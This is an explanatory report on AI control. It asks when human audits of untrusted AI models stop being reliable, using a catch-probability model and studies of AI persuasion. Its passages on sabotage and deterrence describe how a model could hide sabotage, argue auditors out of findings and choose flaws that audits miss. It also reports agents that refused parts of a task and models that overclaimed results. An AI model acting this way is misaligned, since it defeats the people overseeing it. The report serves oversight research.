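# When human auditing of untrusted AI models stops being reliable

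## What a human audit does and the ways it can fail

In a human audit of an AI model's work, a person reads some of what the model has produced (such as a code change, the results of an experiment, or the record of an agent's actions on a computer) and decides whether the developer should accept it. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have long relied on people to watch automated systems, mostly to catch malfunctions. AI developers face a further difficulty because the model may be deliberately working against the auditor, and may be better than the auditor at the work being audited.

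An *untrusted model* is an AI model capable enough that its developer cannot rule out deliberate, concealed misbehaviour. A *trusted model* is a weaker one that the developer judges unlikely to misbehave deliberately and uses to help check the untrusted model. The *auditor* is the person who examines the untrusted model's work and accepts or rejects it. The open question is how capable an untrusted model can become before the auditor's verdict becomes unreliable, and which part of the audit fails first.

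### Why developers use models they do not trust

Developers use untrusted models because these models already do much of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects figures from the companies themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also rated 26% of its research and development in August 2026 as work that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

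Nobody can yet prove that such a model is safe to run without human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) responds to the objection that better training will soon make this oversight unnecessary, arguing that it depends on advances no one has demonstrated. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview states that the company's pre-release audit failed to detect a test model that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

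An "untrusted" model is one whose developer doesn't know enough to be confident it is safe, even if there is no evidence against it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) states that the company knows of no dangerous, coherent goals in that model, but it also lists circumstances that would call this assessment into doubt. One is that the model does nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function, and no human expert routinely reviews that work closely enough to spot serious problems. Human audit is therefore part of the argument for using the model at all. It is a form of *AI control*, which covers safeguards meant to limit the harm an AI system can do even if it is working against its developers.

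### What the auditor sees and decides

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. The overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act, and enough power to do so. In their account, effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

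Some audits at AI companies happen before the work takes effect. Anthropic's staff review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026 the company was keeping some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them by hand. Other audits happen afterwards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI automatically checks its coding agents' finished sessions and sends the suspicious ones to human reviewers.

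Anthropic has published numbers for a similar arrangement. In February 2026 its automatic supervisor raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered out common false positives and summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Two months later the company gave a figure of about 50 records a week.

Auditors rarely see all of a model's raw work. They get a selection, often with a summary and sometimes with the model's own explanation of its actions. AI systems produce much of this material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, warns that oversight becomes circular if AI systems help to write the monitors and logs, because a misbehaving system can then attack the oversight itself.

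After reviewing this material, the auditor can accept the work, reject it, pass it to someone more senior, or ask for an explanation. The auditor can mistakenly let harmful work through or stop innocent work (a false alarm), and can always reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other. An auditor who rejected everything would catch every act of sabotage but make the model useless. The *reliability of an audit* therefore means the probability that it catches and stops harmful work at a stated rate of false alarms.

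### Three failures

An auditor may read harmful work without seeing the flaw, see the flaw but let the model explain it away, or never examine the work properly.

*Concealed sabotage* is harm that a model hides in its work. It succeeds if the auditor does not notice it, and the model does not need to communicate with the auditor. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview commonly writes vulnerable code, overclaims research results and makes simple mistakes that cause a safety measure to look less promising than it is. A deliberate flaw of the same kind would look like one of the model's usual mistakes. In both of its 2026 reports, Anthropic acknowledges that its investigations may not reliably catch subtle misbehaviour that leaves no unambiguous evidence.

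A model can talk an auditor out of a finding only if it can communicate with the auditor, even if only through a comment in the code. For example, the auditor asks about an odd change, the model gives an innocent explanation, and the auditor drops the matter. Anthropic expects that neither of the two models could convincingly justify blatant misbehaviour, but says it has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work.

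Experiments with members of the public suggest that the danger is real, at least for softer decisions. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people recruited online made choices in conversation with an AI system, such as which candidate to hire or whether to let a coding agent into their home directory. When the system had a hidden goal and the participant had no outside help, the final decision matched that goal 65.4% of the time. That figure includes people who would have chosen the same way unprompted, and the participants were taking advice on a choice rather than defending a fault they had found in someone's work. The critique of DeepMind's safety case cites DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

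The remaining way an audit can fail requires no skill from the model. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes organisations that keep human review in name while the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to review effectively. For example, Anthropic's coding tool usually asks employees to approve commands that aren't on a list they have already allowed, but in its February report the company judges this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. A majority of users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without asking. In another Anthropic case, reported on Webull, agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, produces this failure even when the auditor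 has plenty of time.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) provides the standard definitions in this field. *Persuasion* is influence on someone's belief or action that the person could in theory resist, whether or not it relies on sound reasons. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* is persuasion that misrepresents facts or exploits biases in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a type of manipulation that plants a false belief, but playing on someone's emotions can be manipulative without planting one. A later Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), keeps this scheme and emphasizes that manipulation deliberately circumvents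 a person's capacity to reason.

An auditor cannot simply refuse to be persuaded, because most odd-looking work is innocent and a true explanation from the model is often the easiest way to establish that. The auditor needs to accept good explanations and resist bad ones. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice, because real attempts at persuasion mix the two. They also point out that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks a relevant fact. For example, someone may take good advice about feeding a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. A model defending a sabotaged change could likewise tell the auditor only true things about the code and omit the fact that would reveal the sabotage.

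*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) claims that when AI systems argue before a weaker judge, the framing of truthful evidence can shape how the judge interprets it and influence later judgements. Even if a check removed every false statement from a model's explanations, their framing could therefore still influence the auditor.

### The chance of a catch

A small model puts the three failures on one scale. The chance that an audit catches a given harmful attempt is

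q × d × r

where q is the share of the work that an auditor really examines, d is the chance that the auditor notices the flaw in work under examination, and r is the chance that the auditor stands by the finding after hearing whatever the model has to say. Concealment lowers d and manipulation lowers r. Work that nobody reads, or that someone approves at a glance, lowers q.

Suppose auditors examine 10% of the work, notice 60% of the flaws in it and never let anyone talk them out of a finding. The chance of catching any one attempt is 0.10 × 0.60 × 1.00, or 6%. A model that tries repeatedly runs this risk each time, so over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one catch is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

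The actual value of q can be lower than the developer planned for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled both safety filters and logging for outside contractors, so flagged traffic never reached review. The concern there was misuse by people, but a similar gap in the records of a model's work would reduce q to zero for all the unrecorded work.

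The formula also lets us define what fails first. This is the *binding constraint*, the weakness whose repair would raise the audit's reliability most. For two audits that each examine 10% of the work and catch 1% of harmful attempts, we can find the binding constraint by comparing the effect of restoring either d or r to its value in the example above.

| Audit | d | r | Catch per attempt | With d restored to 60% | With r restored to 100% |
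|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws well hidden | 20% | 50% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Auditor easily swayed | 40% | 25% | 1% | 1.5% | 4% |

In the upper row, concealment is the main limit on the audit, so money would do more good spent on finding flaws than on hardening auditors against clever arguments. In the lower row, manipulation is the main limit and the priorities reverse. The amount of reading can also be the main limit. If the developer had meant to examine half of the work but managed only a tenth, restoring q to 50% would raise either audit from 1% to 5%, more than any repair in the table.

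A developer who counts only the final catches could not tell the two rows apart. To separate d from r, the developer needs a *seeded fault* and a record of what the auditor thought before and after hearing the explanation. A seeded fault is a known flaw placed in the work queue to measure how often auditors find it.

### Repeated attempts and rare faults

The 46% above assumes independence. Anthropic's April report makes a related assumption, that a model decides roughly independently at each good opportunity whether to attack. It infers that a model which attacks at all would probably do so more than once and so leave more evidence. That may be right about the model's attempts without showing that an auditor's mistakes are independent, since an argument that sways an auditor once will probably sway the same auditor again.

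The difference can be large. Let q be 10%, d 60% and r 50%, and let the model make 100 attempts. If r applies independently to each attempt, the chance of a catch is 3% per attempt and about 95% over the whole run. Suppose instead that one auditor handles everything, and that half of all auditors give way to the model's usual argument every time while the other half never do. The average r is still 50%, but a developer whose auditor gives way will never catch the model, so the overall chance is only about 50%. Missed flaws can be correlated too, since an auditor who does not know to look for a certain kind of fault will miss every instance of it. Even a high chance of an eventual catch helps only with harm that the developer can undo, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges for its after-the-fact monitoring.

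Rarity can also make most of an auditor's flags false alarms. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, and auditors notice 60% of harmful items but wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones, then for every 1,000 items they will flag about 50 innocent items and, on average, 0.6 harmful ones. Only about 1.2% of the flags are real. An auditor who asks the model about each flag and accepts every explanation will therefore be right about nearly 99% of the flags but will stop no sabotage.

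Reviewers learn this habit on the job. Anthropic says its employees use little caution when approving commands because the overwhelming majority of such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a general pattern in which repeated satisfactory use raises people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. For now, Anthropic's staff usually review Mythos Preview's work because they know its common mistakes, but they will presumably have less reason to do so as the mistakes become rarer.

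### No single "human level"

Because q, d and r depend on different abilities, and a model can be weak at one skill and superhuman at another, we can't simply say that audits work until models reach human level. For example, Anthropic's staff give Mythos Preview tasks that last a day, but it still makes simple mistakes.

No single score captures how manipulative a model is. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six frontier models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to work as agents, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order in every setting and 0 no relation. Akbulut and colleagues studied both how often one model, Gemini 3 Pro, used manipulative tactics and how well those tactics worked, with 10,101 participants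 in three countries. Results differed between public policy, finance and health, and the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict their success.

The *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the model and whoever checks it, therefore needs a stated scale and task. This is true even when the gap is measured in *Elo ratings* (scores used to calculate the chance that one player beats another), as some researchers do when they plot reliability against it.

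Researchers disagree about which weakness matters first. Some think current models can already out-persuade many of the people who would audit them, which makes r the factor to worry about now. Others expect safeguards that include human checks to hold until models are roughly as capable as the experts checking them, although the critique of DeepMind's safety case objects that nobody has shown oversight of AI to work as well as oversight of employees. A third group, including Bodkin and colleagues, thinks the volume of output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand.

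## The view that current models already out-persuade many auditors

An auditor who finds something odd in a model's work will usually ask the model about it. The most pessimistic view of human auditing holds that this exchange is already a weak point, because current models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders and auditors have no special resistance to argument. On this view, a model with something to hide could persuade many auditors to dismiss what they found.

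This view is a claim about r in the formula q × d × r, the chance that the auditor stands by a finding after hearing the model's response. If the developer assumes r is close to 100% but it is really 50%, the audit catches about half as much as the developer thinks. Even an auditor who read everything and missed nothing would stop only half of the sabotage.

On this view, a model can out-persuade auditors without being better than them at the work itself, so an audit could fail earlier than the model's coding or research scores would suggest. There is also little reason to expect auditors to be unusually hard to persuade. Companies presumably choose them for their knowledge of code or experiments, which should help them judge an explanation but is not the same as practice in resisting a fluent opponent.

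The main evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its introduction mentions the "humans tasked with auditing them", but participants in its experiments judged policies and a charity rather than an AI system's work.

### Earlier comparisons

Until recently, models seemed to be about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour. Their search ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most of the comparisons, participants read a single message rather than having a conversation, and results varied widely between studies. In *On the conversational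 persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had demographic information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the pairs where one side did better. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for steering quiz takers to an assigned answer. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time with the human persuaders, and the gap was widest for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). Most people still resisted the wrong answers, and Claude's lead shrank by about a percentage point with each further question.

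### Four experiments against skilled persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human side every advantage. They ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting data), with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals. Each participant rated a proposal on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, and the average of the three ratings was their attitude score. Their randomly assigned partner was an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something neutral. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A typical persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

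A persuader's effect is the difference in final attitude between the people who talked to that persuader and the control group, measured in points that are each one hundredth of the attitude scale. The statistical model adjusts for each person's starting attitude, the policy under discussion and the number of conversations the person had already had. It also allows for some individuals being more persuasive, or more favourable to everything, than others.

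| Human persuaders | How they qualified | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championship level | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Worked for a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare. Even so, they moved attitudes by only 6.9 points relative to the control group, while the AI systems in the first two experiments averaged about 13.9 points.

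Averages could hide a few very persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each of the 318 human persuaders in the first two experiments. Three appeared to beat the AI at the usual threshold of statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone. The AI's lead also held on all ten policies. Of the participants who began by opposing the persuader's position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Switching from opposition to support is more like an auditor reversing a verdict than moving a few points on a scale is.

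These participants differ from auditors in important ways. They were paid online volunteers, many of whom took part several times. They gave opinions on policies, where no test could show them the right answer, and had no responsibility for the outcome. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead only slightly, from 7.0 points for less informed participants to 5.4 for better informed ones, but being well informed about a policy is very different from being an expert on the code under review.

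The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied, and everyone communicated in writing. Someone speaking face to face, or someone the participant already trusted, might have done better. The limit to writing matters less for an audit than for an election campaign, because auditors normally deal with models through text.

The models were following instructions to persuade and to supply plenty of information. An untrusted model trying to protect its sabotage would have to adopt such a strategy on its own, without making the auditor suspicious. The experiments therefore show what models can do when asked, which is the kind of ability that AI control measures are designed around.

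### Persuading people to part with money

People may shift a slider on a survey without being willing to act on their new opinion. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed to raise money for Save the Children against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

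People who talked to Claude gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than people who talked to a canvasser. Relative to the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 points and the canvassers by 6.6, hence the paper's headline figure of "more than 3x". That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Claude's advantage came partly from persuading more people to give, but mostly from larger gifts by those who gave.

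The sums were tiny. An auditor who wrongly approves a change could face consequences far worse than losing 50p, and so may be harder to persuade. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, makes a similar criticism of the stakes and places AI persuasion in general somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Still, participants gave up real money, which makes it hard to dismiss the attitude results as politeness towards the researchers.

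### Why the models won

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and were sent in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained most of the AI's lead, and in their second experiment they tried to reduce it by making changes on both sides.

They first gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead before coaching was 6.0 points when each group of debaters is compared only with the AI conversations in its own experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.) Coaching may have helped a little, but most of the gap remained.

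The researchers then slowed the AI down. Its replies now took about as long to arrive as a debater's and were meant to be about as long, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. To correct for this, the researchers reset the target length every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its final average back to 51. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

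Under these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and did no better than the coached debaters. The model's knowledge and skill at choosing arguments had not changed, so within this experiment, the drop is strong evidence that length and speed matter. The researchers limited both together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

Longer replies have room for more facts. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis found no clear remaining difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit the idea that the AI's advantage came from giving more facts. Constraining the AI lowered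 its scores for strong arguments and for teaching the participant something by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered its scores for being enjoyable or understanding.

This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison between limited and unlimited AI. The number of claims each persuader made was not randomly assigned, and a relation that is strong across 13 group averages can be much weaker across individual conversations. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that fast, long messages may have left people less chance to think of objections.

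An expert auditor might see through a long list of weak arguments, and an auditor who can reread an explanation has time to think of objections. But a model that has worked on a codebase can produce many relevant facts about it, most of them true. If each claim took three minutes to check, an explanation with 37 claims would take the auditor nearly two hours, compared with 36 minutes for one with 12. An auditor with other flags to review is likely to check a few of the claims and accept the rest without checking.

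### False claims that do not feel false

Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that people can sense when a model is lying, which matters for auditors who can't check everything. They used an automated system to extract each persuader's factual claims and check them by searching the web, and they asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense of having been lied to was 0.05, which is close to zero. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

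If auditors are no better at this, they will be almost as suspicious of a model's honest explanations as of its dishonest ones. This is the most important result for auditing, because asking a model for an explanation is useful only if the auditor can tell good explanations from bad.

The result may look worse than it is, because the participants, unlike an auditor, had no particular reason to look for lies, and because an automated fact-checker makes mistakes, which tend to pull a correlation of this kind towards zero. An auditor can also open the file or run the test that the model's output mentions, but then the protection comes from the check and covers only the claims that the auditor has time to check.

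The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more hopeful. He calls fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness" because reality ultimately limits what anyone can credibly claim. The data only partly support this. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation between groups, while the total number of claims, true or not, accounted for 89%.

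Stafford adds that people can decline to engage with persuasive text, though for an auditor that would mean rejecting a lot of innocent work.

### Talking people out of right answers

Policy opinions are a poor stand-in for an auditor's findings because code either has a flaw or doesn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come closer to auditing in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which uses questions with correct answers about physics, probability, logic and general facts.

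Their third experiment tested something very like r. Students answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each discussion, and the others got no feedback. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued against the student's answer.

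Across the conversations, 42% of the students gave up their correct answer. When other students saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer, 17% gave theirs up, so most of the effect came from the discussion. The earlier example of an audit, with q at 10% and d at 60%, catches 6% of attempts when the auditor never gives way. The table shows what would happen in that example if auditors gave way as often as these students did.

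| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Feedback | Students who gave up the right answer | Implied r | Catch per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 33% | 2.0% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 79% | 4.7% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 62% | 3.7% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 52% | 3.1% |

The top row is the one that should worry a developer. A model that does good work nearly all the time, and whose users can see that the work is good, has the same kind of record as the assistant that had been right four times out of four. It would have the most credit with the auditor on the one occasion when it was lying. Without feedback, the students followed an assistant that had always been wrong at least as readily as one that had always been right. (The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.)

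Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with untrained human persuaders. Across all the questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. When defending a false answer on the final question, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%. Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% realised that it was an AI, and 69% of those who did ended up agreeing with it on the final question. Knowing that an explanation comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect an auditor much.

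Even people who spot an error may misjudge its cause. In the first experiment, participants saw one assistant argue for the wrong answer four times in a row and learned the truth each time. When asked afterwards, they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. An auditor in that position might stand by a finding and have the flaw fixed, but record it as another honest mistake.

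The students could not look anything up, and the questions were ones people tend to get wrong. How easy an answer is to check seems to matter a great deal. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, as anyone can confirm by doubling once. Models told to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations, compared with 8% for false answers overall. A flaw that an auditor can demonstrate in one step would probably be just as hard to explain away. Sabotage that shows up only as a questionable choice of method or an odd but defensible design leaves the model much more room to argue. Trained checkers may also resist persuasion better than students, which an experiment on professional analysts tests more directly.

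### Why fading effects are little comfort

The effects of these conversations mostly faded within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the policies again, five to ten months after talking about them. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

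If a persuasive effect fades over time, that is a serious limitation for someone trying to win an election. It matters less in auditing, because an auditor often decides within minutes of reading the explanation. If a reviewer approves a harmful code change, the change goes in even if the reviewer later stops believing the argument for it. The relevant measurement for auditing is therefore the one taken immediately after the conversation.

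The follow-up also does not show how quickly the effect wears off, because it includes no measurements between the end of the conversation and five months later. Requiring auditors to wait overnight before deciding might therefore remove most of the effect or almost none of it.

Each new piece of work also gives the model another conversation with the auditor, and it is unclear whether people build up resistance over many conversations. In a study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI over the course of ten questions, particularly when it argued for wrong answers. They seem to have grown wary after catching it in an error they were sure about. Auditors would have few chances to catch such errors if the sabotage were well hidden.

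## The view that safeguards hold up to roughly human-level systems

People who are more hopeful about auditing reason from companies' experience with human employees. Companies already employ people who can out-argue their managers and who know the work better than anyone checking it. A few of these employees are dishonest, but very few have ruined a company. On this view, if a company's safeguards would contain a skilled engineer who secretly wanted to do harm, they should also contain an AI model that codes, hides things and argues about as well as that engineer.

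The claim covers only models of roughly human skill. Nobody has experience supervising a worker far more capable than anyone they could hire, and people who hold this view expect supervision to get harder quickly once models pass human level. Up to that level, they expect an auditor's chance of noticing a flaw (d) and chance of then standing by the finding (r) to stay high enough to be useful. They can accept that models beat professional persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and still doubt that this ability would get sabotage past a competent auditor.

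### What favours the auditor

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, but an auditor can open any file, run the code and reject a change without asking the model anything. Without a conversation, r stays close to 100%, because the model can influence the auditor only through comments it has left in the work. Refusing to talk does create extra work. In the earlier example of rare faults, rejecting every flagged item would mean redoing about 50 innocent changes to stop, on average, 0.6 harmful ones. A developer might gladly accept that for the code that guards its most sensitive systems. For everyday work it would look wasteful, and auditors would soon go back to asking the model for explanations.

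A model that fails also exposes itself. A company that catches a dishonest employee loses one employee, but a developer that catches a model sabotaging its work can stop using every copy. Let c be the chance of a catch, G the value to the model of a successful attempt, and L what it loses if the developer catches it. The attempt is worth making only if

(1 − c) × G > c × L

In the first worked example, where the chance of a catch (c) is 6%, L would have to be about 16 times G to deter the model. If auditors examined half of the work instead of a tenth, c would rise to 30% and L would need to be only 2.3 times G. The threat of exposure therefore adds the most deterrence when the audit is already fairly good.

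The model also has to identify a flaw the auditors would miss. Suppose it has ten equally promising ways to hide a flaw, and the audit would catch nine. A model that can't tell them apart has a 90% chance of being caught, but one that has read the audit procedures, or has learned from past corrections what auditors overlook, may be able to pick the tenth. Deterrence works only if people recognise the sabotage as deliberate. If a flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, the model faces little penalty for it. And if the developer responds only by training away the tricks that auditors catch, the model may be left with the ones they miss.

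Organisations have a long history of dealing with dishonest insiders. Banks separate the job of making a payment from the job of approving it, and some require staff to take leave so that a colleague will see their books. These methods don't require anyone to judge the insider's character or win an argument with them. Unlike employers, AI developers can record everything a model does and give it the same task many times to see whether its behaviour changes. But dishonest employees fear prison and the loss of their income, and nobody knows whether a model has any comparable fear.

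Developers also do not mainly train models to persuade. A computer can test a piece of code and reward the model if the code passes, but finding out whether an argument convinced someone requires a person. Practising on large numbers of people is expensive, and practising on other AI systems may teach tricks that don't work on humans. Deliberate training does make a difference. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), an earlier study of 19 models and 707 political issues, included some models trained specifically for persuasion. That training mattered more than the size of the model, according to Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

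This supports the hopeful view less than it seems to. Simon also reports that instructing a model to pack in more information made it more persuasive, so even if a developer doesn't train for persuasion, much of the ability may still be easy to elicit. Developers also commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. This rewards making work look good to the person judging it, which is close to the skill a model would need to mislead an auditor.

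### Winning a conversation and having influence in the world

If AI systems were better persuaders than the best humans, one might expect to see the consequences by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, and argues that there is no evidence of them persuading people on a comparable scale outside studies. The lack of evidence is not conclusive, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, but it counts against the idea that today's models can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

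Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, explains this by distinguishing the ability to persuade someone during a conversation from the ability to influence people in the world. He writes that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, and that the hard parts are getting someone's attention and changing a view they already hold. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign would therefore save only about a quarter to a half of its costs, even if the conversations themselves were very cheap.

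The attention problem doesn't arise for an untrusted model, because the auditor's job is to read its work and explanations. Simon's other obstacle might help an auditor who has already concluded that something is wrong. But many of the students Jones and colleagues tested gave up correct answers they had been confident in.

In October 2026, the research organisation Forethought published the most explicit estimate of AI's overall persuasive ability. Linch, who wrote it, defines four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job (a salesperson making sales, for example), the best humans, and a level meaningfully above them. Linch's best guess is that current AI lies between the first two.

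This estimate uses a very broad definition of persuasion that covers changing someone's mind in conversation, building relationships, capturing attention, reshaping what large groups believe, inventing new ideologies and, explicitly, deception. Linch takes the experiments as the main evidence for the upper end of the range and thinks they may understate what the models could do, partly because ethical and practical limits keep researchers from drawing out a model's full ability. The evidence for a lower estimate is that AI persuasion seems to have much less reach and effect in the world than professional-level ability would suggest. With "moderate uncertainty", Linch gives more weight to this overall impression than to the "limited experimental evidence".

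One of Linch's own examples counts against this view. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments by its model GPT-4o in the style of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them, and the ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile of human contributors. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The two figures measure different things, since the first comes from raters and the second from users who said they had changed their views. The accounts also lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counsellor. Even so, the model did better on the forum than the contractors' ratings suggested. The people it persuaded had asked to hear opposing arguments, which puts them in much the same position as an auditor who asks a model for an explanation.

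Forethought's estimate covers many kinds of influence, which makes it a problem to apply to auditing. To get a bad change approved, a model needs to answer one person's questions in writing about work it knows well, not found a movement or win a stranger's attention. A system could be excellent at this and mediocre at most other kinds of influence, so r could still be low even if the system's overall influence is estimated to be below professional level.

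### The employee analogy in DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind relied on the comparison with employees in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published a detailed critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

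DeepMind assumes that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It argues that such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company. To cause severe harm under comparable oversight, a misaligned model would therefore need "top human-level stealth", the ability to act undetected as well as the most skilled humans can. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and the setting it is working in. Showing that the model lacks either ability is enough to complete the argument, and DeepMind tested for both.

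The reviewers mainly object to the premise. DeepMind labels its evidence for the claim about employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no worked examples, case studies or data, and they call it "an intuitive analogy". They also say that DeepMind never specifies what the oversight consists of, or whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without these details, readers can't check whether oversight of the model is comparable to oversight of staff.

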